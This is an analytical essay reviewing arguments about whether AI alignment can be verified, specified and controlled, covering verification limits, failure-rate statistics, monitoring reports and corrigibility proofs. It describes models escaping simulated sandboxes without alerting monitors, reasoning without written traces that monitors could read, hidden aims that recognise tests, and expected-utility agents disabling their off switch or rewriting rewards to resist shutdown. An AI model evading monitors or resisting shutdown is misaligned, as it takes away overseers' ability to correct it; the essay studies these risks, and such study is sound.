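Agarwal illustrates the argument about testing with a simple system. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

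Suppose a tester tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the output is 1 every time. Then θ is below 0.1, but it could still be 0.06 or 0.09, which would make the system misaligned, so a sound check must refuse to certify it. The check must also refuse every aligned system that gives the same nine results, so it wrongly rejects all those with θ between 0 and 0.05, an interval of width 0.05. Agarwal shows that with n tests, the standard for alignment can always fall where a sound check wrongly rejects an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). That is 0.05 for nine tests and 0.0005 for 999. More tests shrink the interval but never remove it, and a fast check has time for only a limited number.

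In this example, though, the tester knows that the standard is 0.05 and can remove nearly all of the difficulty by testing x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's formula holds only if the tester must choose all the inputs before learning the standard. Even a tester who doesn't know the standard can do better by using each result to choose the next input. Each test can then halve the range in which θ might lie, so nine tests narrow it to 1/512 of its original width.

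A checker that can read θ needs no tests, because it only has to compare one number with 0.05. Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, including θ, but in the proof counts only the inputs the checker tries.

This gap in the proof undermines Agarwal's claim that the two arguments are independent. Agarwal holds that limited testing would prevent certification even if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems. But such a method would also quickly decide whether a ReLU network obeys a simple rule on all of the infinitely many inputs in a range. It would reason about the weights instead of trying inputs one at a time, much as the software proofs for Anthropic's 123 libraries cover more inputs than anyone could test. So when the rule is simple and the checker has the weights, the argument about testing adds nothing to the argument about computing.

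It does apply to people who can only send a model inputs and see its outputs, such as customers and many outside evaluators, which is a good reason to give evaluators more access. Access to the weights may help less than the example suggests, however, because θ directly specifies what the simple system will do, and nobody can work out a language model's behaviour from its billions of weights in the same way.

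### Giving up one of the three properties

Solvers such as Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, give up speed to be sound and complete for simple rules. Their running time can grow exponentially, but Agarwal considers them practical for components of moderate size, such as the controller inside a machine.

A check can be fast and still never approve an unsafe system if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. Interval bound propagation is one such check. It takes the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. These ranges are often wider than necessary, so the check can reject a safe network. Suppose two units each output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the method uses only the range of each output, so it puts the result between −1 and 1.

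Agarwal tried this on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region. From 64% upwards it was inconclusive, and for the whole region it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats this as the predicted loss of completeness, but the network gave the right answer on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the region. If it does, the method was right not to certify it. Cutting the region into many small boxes and checking each one would give tighter ranges but require more computing.

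Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in the remaining group, which gives up soundness. These methods include benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. That figure comes from a particular set of prompts and guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour on others. Such evaluations aren't strictly complete either, since a well-aligned model can score poorly. Agarwal avoids this problem by defining completeness relative to the score instead of alignment itself.

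Wrongly rejecting a safe model does far less harm than passing a dangerous one, so a check for existential risk most needs to be sound, meaning it never passes a dangerous model, and fast. Agarwal's result allows a check with both properties, but Agarwal treats it as an open question how much such a check could certify for a model as large as today's language models.

### Yao's tolerance for error

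*The Alignment Trap*, in which Yao calls alignment a logical contradiction, claims that these barriers remain even when a small amount of error is allowed. If so, results like these would rule out much more than perfect safety, and objecting that nobody needs a perfect system would not answer them.

The proof starts with a logical formula that has m true-or-false variables, and so 2ᵐ possible inputs. Yao imagines an AI that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. This AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether it is true for every input is coNP-complete, which means roughly that one counterexample is enough to disprove it, but proving that none exists can be extremely hard. Tolerating an error rate of up to ε leaves the problem just as hard if ε is below 2⁻ᵐ, because an AI that is unsafe on even one input has an error rate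 of at least 2⁻ᵐ.

The proof covers only tolerances too small to allow a single bad input. With ten variables, for example, there are 1,024 inputs, and the tolerance must be below 1 in 1,024. The proof therefore shows that perfect safety is hard to verify, and calling the standard "nearly perfect" doesn't change this if it still forbids every error.

Yao nevertheless concludes that realistic standards, such as one failure in a billion, can't be verified for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, so the tolerance it covers shrinks as systems grow more complex. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and a system with 29 bits of input has about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. A system that takes four characters of text, at eight bits each, is already outside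 the range of the proof. For a larger system, random sampling can distinguish an error rate well below one in a billion from one well above it, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on m.

Yao also offers a general theorem meant to extend results about perfect safety to every tolerance above zero. According to the theorem, AI systems within the tolerance make up a vanishing share of all possible systems. The proof assumes that the systems acceptable under a loose standard are a subset of those acceptable under a strict one, but the reverse is true. If we tolerated an error rate of 100%, for example, every system would be acceptable.

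What remains of the claim depends on three assumptions: that the AI can imitate any logical formula, that the checker must reach the right verdict on every such AI, and that not one bad input is acceptable. Yao defends focusing on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI with hostile aims would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input for a given AI, but the theorem is about the AI that is hardest for a given checker to judge. An AI that searches for such situations doesn't necessarily have a network that is hard to check.

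The defence works better if somebody designs the AI to defeat inspection. Yao describes a system whose unsafe behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. As described, it misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a set of ten random tests would miss the problem only about once in a thousand tries. A system that misbehaved only on a single secret input would be much harder to catch. Großmann cites a related result by Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), who proved that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. These results show that dangerous systems can be very well hidden, but not that ordinary training produces such systems. Such concealment matters a great deal if developers let AI systems design their successors.

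### Whether "nearly safe" is enough

Even a one-in-a-million failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million independent uses, and ten million uses make a failure almost certain. To keep the chance below 1% over a million uses, developers need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million.

Showing that failure rates are this low takes many trials. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about three million trials. So testers need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. To show that the rate is below one in a hundred million, they need about 300 million trials without a failure.

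Civil aviation has a still stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Showing this by test flights alone would take three billion hours, or one aircraft flying for about 340,000 years. Engineers rely largely on backups instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Such independence is much harder to arrange with AI, because two copies of a model have the same weights and can fail for the same reason at the same time. Navaie treats the aviation figure as an analogy and not a target, since alignment lacks comparable accident statistics, a well-defined list of ways to fail and stable conditions in which to measure failures.

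The total number of failures also matters less than what happens after each one. Suppose an AI system performs a billion tasks a year and fails at one in a million, or about a thousand. If one in a thousand of those failures is irrecoverable, the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure during the year is again about 63%. If only one in a million is irrecoverable, the chance is about 0.1%. Limiting what the system can do on its own or keeping backups makes failures easier to survive, which can reduce the danger as much as making them rarer.

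Yao overlooks the difference between errors and catastrophes when calculating that an AI making a thousand decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. Yao defines the error rate to include every unsafe output, however minor, but defines a catastrophe as an output whose harm exceeds a critical level. An AI that gave 31 pieces of mildly harmful advice a year would have the same error rate as one that caused 31 disasters.

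Navaie calls safety a problem of "evidence of absence", because researchers have to justify confidence that something will never happen and cannot ethically test a system until it causes a disaster. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe, but compares this with medicine, where trials make treatments much more reliable even though they cannot cover every patient. This comparison is fair for harms that doctors can detect and correct, but less reassuring about a harm that could happen only once because it would leave nobody to learn from it.

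The most serious difficulty is that an AI's failures may not be independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden hostile aim, and that such a model would recognise every test and behave well. Good behaviour is then equally likely whether or not the model has the aim, so after three million successful trials the chance is still 1%. The calculation with three million trials therefore measures only the risk of accidents under test conditions. To estimate the risk of deliberate deception, developers need other evidence, such as tests that the model cannot recognise or a way of finding its aims in its weights.

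### What safety judgements rested on in late 2026

No developer of advanced AI has a certificate of the kind Agarwal discusses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead bases its argument on a series of probability judgements. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities to act undetected, and very unlikely that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

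METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

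A judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each more capable model, and it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be safe. Such judgements may already be getting harder to support. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access to Anthropic's data, again found that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

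There is also no agreed way to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies rarely make claims about safety that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on the benchmarks.

Without a certificate, developers rely partly on monitoring the models at work. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI can read this text or check the actions, and raise an alarm. In December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that monitoring is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

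One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. If a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to work with.

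AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The increase is worrying, but the test was deliberately favourable to escape. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

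These measurements show a trend among current models, and no theorem requires it to continue. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers could choose to make models that are easier to monitor, or give hard-to-monitor models less access to the outside world. Either step would make the models somewhat less useful.

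## Aligning an AI with all human values, or only with a rule to accept shutdown

A perfect method for checking an AI against a specification would be useless until people decided what to specify. They could specify everything that people value, or only that the AI lets people switch it off. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has written a paper on each. One argues that aligning an AI with all human values is intractable, and the other constructs a mathematical agent that provably accepts shutdown. If both are right, whether alignment has a solution depends on which specification people choose.

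### How much agents must say to agree

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AIs, about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The number of possible states is D. For example, a task that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has D = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

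The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real and update them as they exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε, with probability above 1 − δ. If a person expects a reply to score 0.80 for honesty and the AI expects 0.60, they have to keep exchanging messages until the gap is at most ε.

To make agreement as easy as possible, Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose or garble a message. If agreement is hard even then, it should be no easier for real people and real AIs. However, the standard also requires every pair of people to agree with each other, which no society has ever achieved or needed.

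The most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and beliefs, every possible method of communication needs at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives, N the number of agents and ε the tolerance. With 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 100 × 10² × 6.64, or about 66,000 bits, before a constant factor that the formula leaves out. That is roughly four pages of plain text. A million objectives would need about 83 megabytes, less than the size of a film file.

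Even the N² factor looks too high. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a proof in which each agent holds a number and the objective depends on the total. Any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to agree, and Nayebi adds up these bits over all pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. Among ten agents, nine can send their numbers to the tenth, who sends the total back to each of them, so 18 messages replace 45 separate exchanges. The proof therefore supports growth in proportion to N, not N². For eight billion people and 100 objectives, N² gives 4 × 10²² bits, while N gives about 5 × 10¹², which fits on a one-terabyte drive.

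The claim that "all human values" are intractable therefore depends on M, because the bound becomes unmanageable only if human values consist of astronomically many separate objectives, such as one for every state of a complicated task. Nayebi offers this as a possibility but does not show that it is true. The objectives in the proof are also unrelated, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others, whereas human values overlap a great deal. Someone who learns that a friend hates being lied to about money can guess how she would feel about many other lies.

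Some readers have added that a language model picks up much of the information about human values from ordinary text before anyone starts to align it. Nayebi has replied that the information still has to come from somewhere. That is correct, but people have already written the text, so getting the information from it takes far less work than getting the same number of bits from new conversations.

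### When the number of states matters

A second bound can be enormous even for a short list of values. For M objectives and N agents, it is proportional to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of possible states of the task and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If the task depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With ν at 0.1, ten agents with 100 objectives would then need about 10³³ bits. If D were only 1,000, they would need about a million.

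For realistic lists of values, this bound matters most, but it holds only under extra assumptions. The agents must work out a common set of initial beliefs by solving a particular set of equations before they settle the objectives. No single bit may change the probabilities by more than a fixed factor, and the agents' initial knowledge must fit a special pattern. Nayebi considers these conditions natural, but they describe one way of reaching agreement, and the bound does not cover others.

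Agents need far fewer messages to agree if they start with the same beliefs. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two such agents can agree after about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is a million messages, again ignoring constant factors.

Nayebi also proves that rational agents can always reach agreement after at most about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. This upper bound depends on D in the same way as the second lower bound, but is otherwise far larger. For the 100 objectives and ten agents, with both tolerances at 0.01, the second term alone is 10²¹. These results therefore don't settle whether agreement in an ordinary case takes a few pages of text or far more than people have ever written. Nayebi concludes that "alignment is tractable in principle, yet only when we restrain objectives".

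If agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they need about 1/ν samples to find a difference of size ν. Nayebi considers a disagreement about a single state so rare that ν is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states. With only 100 states, finding it would take about 3 × 10⁴³ samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large tasks.

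The proof does not fully support that inference. Samples will miss such a state, but the AI is equally unlikely to meet it by chance. The danger arises if the AI searches for states that its designers overlooked, and the theorem does not show that it will. Either way, Nayebi is right to advise testers to concentrate on the states where a mistake would do the most damage instead of trying to cover all states evenly.

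### When people want different things

Messages can tell an AI what each person wants, but they cannot make everyone want the same thing. By Arrow's theorem on voting, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
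- No single person dictates the result.

Suppose five people are deciding how an AI should handle questions about dangerous chemicals. Three of them rank refusal first, answers with warnings second, and full answers last. The other two rank answers with warnings first, full answers second, and refusal last. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, warnings win with seven points, against six for refusal and two for full answers. But if full answers, which nobody ranked first, are removed from the list, refusal beats warnings by three votes to two. The points system breaks Arrow's second condition, and any replacement will break one of his three conditions for some set of rankings.

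There are ways around Arrow's theorem. If the options lie along a single scale, from strict to permissive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent order. A rule can also take account of how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out, but it then needs a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

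Several writers have applied such theorems to AI. According to Großmann, Peter Eckersley (2018) used impossibility results about social choice to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Eckersley proposed leaving an AI uncertain about its objective, so that it would not pursue one disputed answer to the end. Ge and colleagues (2024) found that the standard methods for turning people's comparisons of AI outputs into a training reward can violate basic consistency conditions, and they designed alternatives that do better.

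Großmann, writing in November 2026, argues more broadly that human values do not provide a single, fixed target for alignment. Aligning an AI with them requires deciding whose values count and how to weigh them, and finding out what those people want, which their behaviour only partly reveals. These values also change over time, as views on sexuality and acceptable speech have in recent decades. An AI may itself cause some of the change. If daily contact with AI systems makes people more willing to let them act alone, a system that has not improved could meet a standard it would have failed a few years earlier.

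This last difficulty goes beyond ordinary disagreement because the AI helps shape the values by which it is judged. Politicians and advertisers also change what people want, but an AI that talks to a billion people a week could do so on a much larger scale. Training it to win approval would give it an incentive to do so.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people then have to define a fair process. They do, and they disagree about procedures too, but they have settled on workable ones before. Arrow's theorem applies to every election with three or more candidates, and countries still hold elections under imperfect rules because the alternative is usually worse. Parliaments and juries deal with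 this kind of conflict every week, so it cannot be what makes AI risk different in kind.

Arrow's theorem is also a poor argument that extinction can't be avoided. His first condition requires the group to prefer survival if everybody does, and almost everybody does. Disagreement matters more for the other half of the definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because one group may see such a loss in a future that another considers wonderful. This is a good reason to want an AI that people can correct later.

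### Why an off switch is hard to specify

Letting people switch an AI off is a much smaller request than sharing their values. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky nevertheless found in 2015 that it was hard to state as a goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It shuts down when people press the button.
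2. It does not stop them from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. Any other agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if somebody presses its off button first, which has a 20% chance of happening. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 8 points. If it disables the button, it gets 10. An AI that tries to maximize its expected points will therefore prefer to disable the button, even if it doesn't fear death or resent its makers.

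Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates the opposite problem. With 15 points for shutdown, it does best by pressing the button itself or frightening someone into pressing it. With exactly 10 points, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to give up even a fraction of a point to repair a broken button or make sure that the agents it builds have a shutdown button. Nayebi notes that this approach, called utility indifference, does not ensure honesty either. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* traces the difficulty to goals that concern only future states of the world, arguing that corrigibility does not fit such goals.

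The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise with three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it may sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed.

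One of the conditions is completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or being exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between shutting down and finishing one report, but prefers finishing two reports to finishing one, it must also prefer finishing two reports to shutting down. That gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. An agent that didn't care how many reports it finished would avoid this problem but would be useless.

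Thornley's theorems rule out a combination of conditions, so a designer can avoid the problem by dropping one of them. Thornley proposes dropping completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options. Some people cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would not change that. An agent could likewise lack any preference between an early shutdown and a late one, even if the late one brought slightly better results. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave in roughly this way.

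*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses another proposal, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Such an AI would not resist shutdown, but it might do something alarming to make people shut it down sooner. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that satisfy all five requirements and a sixth, so Nayebi's construction was not the first claimed to do this. It also gives an example of an agent that satisfies all of them but is still less corrigible than people would want.

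### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi first considers an agent that maximises a single reward summed over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent earns 1 point per step while running, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, staying on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. It earns nothing after shutdown, so it resists being shut down. If it can also rewrite its reward to 2.1 points per step, it will, because staying on is then worth 21 points. It will also go through a catastrophe to reach something valuable if its reward fails to penalise the catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment that offers these opportunities.

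The proposed way around the problem is to split the reward into five goals and weight the more important ones so heavily that the others can never override them. The example weights in the last column meet Nayebi's conditions in a simple case where the penalty for side effects is either zero or one point.

| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for permission | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
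| Keep the off switch working | 0, or as low as −1 for changing the chance that it works | 5 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Avoid side effects | 0, or −1 for changing what people could still achieve | 3 |
| Do the task | From −1 to +1 | 1 |

The worst an agent can do while waiting for permission is to lie, cause side effects and fail at the task, which scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. The best it can do while acting without permission is to tell the truth, cause no side effects and succeed completely, which scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting always scores higher, however attractive the task. The weights have to be more extreme when penalties can be small. If the smallest side effect carries a penalty of a thousandth of a point, avoiding side effects must have more than 2,000 times the weight of the task.

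Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best strategy is always to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, avoid side effects and only then pursue the task. The scores reward waiting for permission above everything else, which makes the result less surprising. But it does show that the requirements for a single agent are consistent with one another, even when neither the agent nor the person can see the whole situation. The agent therefore appears to be a counterexample to the claim that a goal of accepting shutdown contains a logical contradiction.

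The construction also narrows the negative result. Nayebi's agent multiplies the five scores by their weights and adds them up, so it too maximises a single number. The negative result rules out only a reward that treats shutdown as worthless and puts no limit on what the agent can gain by resisting it. Nayebi acknowledges that the agent adds the scores, but argues that the gaps between the weights distinguish this sum from such a reward.

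Accepting shutdown does not make an agent beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, a person approves every request, and the agent obediently carries out a harmful action each time. To guarantee a benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the person says no whenever acting would be worse than shutting down, given what the person can see and what the agent has told them. The guarantee also assumes that shutting down at once does no harm on average.

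### Errors, long runs and hacked agents

A real AI would have to learn the five scores from data, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi proves that, for one round, the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in planning. With the weights in the table and an error of 0.001 in each, the agent has at most about a 1.2% chance of acting alone, lying or causing side effects.

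The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, a kind of average, but the theorem applies only if the error stays within a limit in every situation. A model could judge honesty correctly in a billion conversations and very wrongly in one that nobody thought to test. Its average error would be tiny, but the theorem would not apply to it.

The guarantee weakens quickly over many rounds because it requires the agent to care much less about each round than about the one before. Otherwise, a later gain could outweigh a broken rule now. Nayebi (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, allows each round to count for up to a third as much as the previous one, unless designers limit later rewards further. That limit is too high, because the proof compares the weight on side effects with the sum of all the weights. Three of the other weights must be larger than the weight on side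 effects, which brings the limit below a ninth.

The bound on the chance of failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At a third, ten rounds multiply the one-round errors by about 29,500, and at a ninth, by more than 400 million. The agent may fail less often than the bound allows, but after a few rounds the bound is useful only if the errors are almost zero. With no errors, the agent never fails, however many rounds it plays.

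Two further guarantees are even weaker. For the first, Nayebi adds a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If the agent breaks no rules, the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%, which is too high a limit to be reassuring. The second, that people benefit over many rounds, applies only if every round is expected to go as well as it possibly could and there are no errors.

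All of this assumes the agent keeps its five goals. The proof for many rounds also assumes a fixed limit on every later reward, so it does not cover the reward-rewriting trick from the negative result. Nayebi would therefore build the goals in permanently and have every agent created by the original inherit them. If an attacker rewrites them anyway, no algorithm can decide for every resulting agent whether it will ever break the rules, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Nayebi extends this result to agents that can consult the records of oversight schemes, such as human-judged debates between AIs.

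An inspector can still do a limited check by running the agent many times, for a fixed number of steps each time, and counting the violations. Nayebi proves that this takes a manageable amount of computing and doesn't require the inspector to reveal the model's weights or its users' data. However, the check in the preprint passes an agent if the estimated chance of a violation is below one in four, so an agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter threshold would need more runs but no new mathematics. Even with more runs, the check would not catch an agent that behaves well until the inspection is over.

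### From the theorem to a trained model

In the preprint, Nayebi calls the construction the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi more accurately calls it a formal solution within the off-switch game and writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

A language model gets its goals from training, and it may learn an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the one its developers intended. Großmann points to cases of goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The theorem describes an agent that actually maximises the five scores, or comes close. It doesn't cover how to train such an agent or how to tell whether training has succeeded.

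One reader raised a related doubt about strict priorities, which is that an agent that puts permission far above everything else might keep making tiny improvements to its chances of having permission and never reach the task. Nayebi answers that the four safety goals test only the present step. The agent passes the first test by waiting, and then has nothing more to gain from it. The reader accepted this for the mathematical agent but still thought it would be hard to train a real AI to consider only the present step for safety while planning far ahead in its work.

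Another reader pointed out that none of the five goals forbids killing everyone, even though that would leave nobody to correct the AI. Nayebi replied that the goal of avoiding side effects covers this, since killing everyone would eliminate almost every option the world had. Whether it does depends on which options the designers list, so they still face some of the difficulty of specifying human values.

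It is also unclear how urgent the problem is. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quotes an earlier argument that an AI will by default look for ways to avoid shutdown once it understands that shutdown would end its actions. A reader commented there that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already seemed to understand this, and doubted that anyone expected it to hack Anthropic to avoid retirement. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which understanding alone is enough. It is weaker evidence about systems that pursue long-term goals more consistently and have a realistic chance of succeeding.

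The demands on people may be the hardest to meet. Nayebi's agent asks before every action, while companies use AI agents largely because they can take thousands of steps without asking. An agent could ask only about important steps, but then a person or the agent itself has to decide which steps are important. The guarantee of benefit also holds only if the person refuses whenever acting would be worse than shutting down. Most people could do that for a plan to book flights. But if the plan came from a system that understands chemistry, finance or computer security far better than they do, they would be relying on its truthful summary of one they could not assess themselves.

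## Keeping control of a more intelligent system indefinitely

For people to keep control, an AI that accepts shutdown when first switched on must keep accepting it through every later upgrade, and so must every system it helps to build. Yampolskiy thinks people cannot control a superintelligence for long, because it would be so much more intelligent than they are and every form of control has a serious drawback. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several summaries of Landry's reasoning, reach the same conclusion through an argument from evolution that does not require the AI to be hostile.

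### Four ways to stop a car

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of his paper, Yampolskiy uses this order to distinguish four kinds of control:

- Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place.
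- Under aligned control, it guesses why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to find a toilet, and drives to a rest area.
- Under delegated control, it decides what would be best for the passenger without waiting for an order, and might stop at a gym.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these types of control gives people both safety and control, so they can be "protected or respected, but not both". In his view, a machine that obeys people literally will also carry out their foolish and malicious orders, while one that decides for itself takes control away from them. He thinks implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

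Safety and control conflict only when somebody wants something dangerous. A self-driving car can't both obey a drunk passenger who wants to take the wheel and keep that passenger safe, but it can do both for a sober one who wants to go to the station. Societies also accept compromises between safety and control. British shops sell paracetamol but limit the size of the packs, which makes overdoses less likely and restricts buyers very little. Yampolskiy's argument rules out complete safety together with complete control, but people could still have a great deal of both.

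People can also hand over some decisions and keep others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A taxi passenger gives up steering but still chooses the destination and can get out. People might likewise let a superintelligence make most decisions, provided they could still dismiss it, but ensuring that they could is again the problem of corrigibility.

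Yampolskiy himself notes that babies are in the care of parents far more intelligent than they are, so losing control need not mean disaster. If the control problem is defined widely, so that it requires only a good outcome for people, handing control to an AI could even be a solution. But it would be risky, because people would be as unable as babies to correct a bad guardian. Evolution gave parents strong reasons to care for their children, and nothing comparable guarantees that an AI will care for people.

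### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is closer to a proof. He imagines someone giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. There is therefore at least one order that an obedient AI can neither follow nor refuse, so he concludes that complete explicit control is impossible.

An AI cannot follow the order "Disobey!", but this matters very little, because no person can follow it either. An army does not lose control of a private when a sergeant shouts "Disobey!" at him. The problem arises because the order refers to its own obedience, which orders such as "stop the car" and "switch yourself off" do not. A designer could have the AI do nothing and report the contradiction, much as a calculator shows an error when someone divides by zero.

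Yampolskiy's more practical worries about obedience are conflicting orders, the ambiguity of language, and "perverse instantiation", in which a machine follows an order literally but in a way nobody wanted. King Midas had this problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Lawyers who draft contracts face it too, but they can usually amend the contract later.

### Predicting and understanding a superintelligence

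In Daily Philosophy's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, Yampolskiy says that "you cannot know what a smarter system will do". His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

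The proof doesn't rule out predicting a system without matching its intelligence. A person with a pencil and enough paper could find a chess program's next move by working through its instructions. This might take centuries, but it wouldn't require any talent for chess. People could also predict what an AI will do by running a copy of it on the same inputs. The proof therefore shows at most that people can't predict a superintelligence by thinking as it does. This limit still matters, because a copy might recognise that it is in a test.

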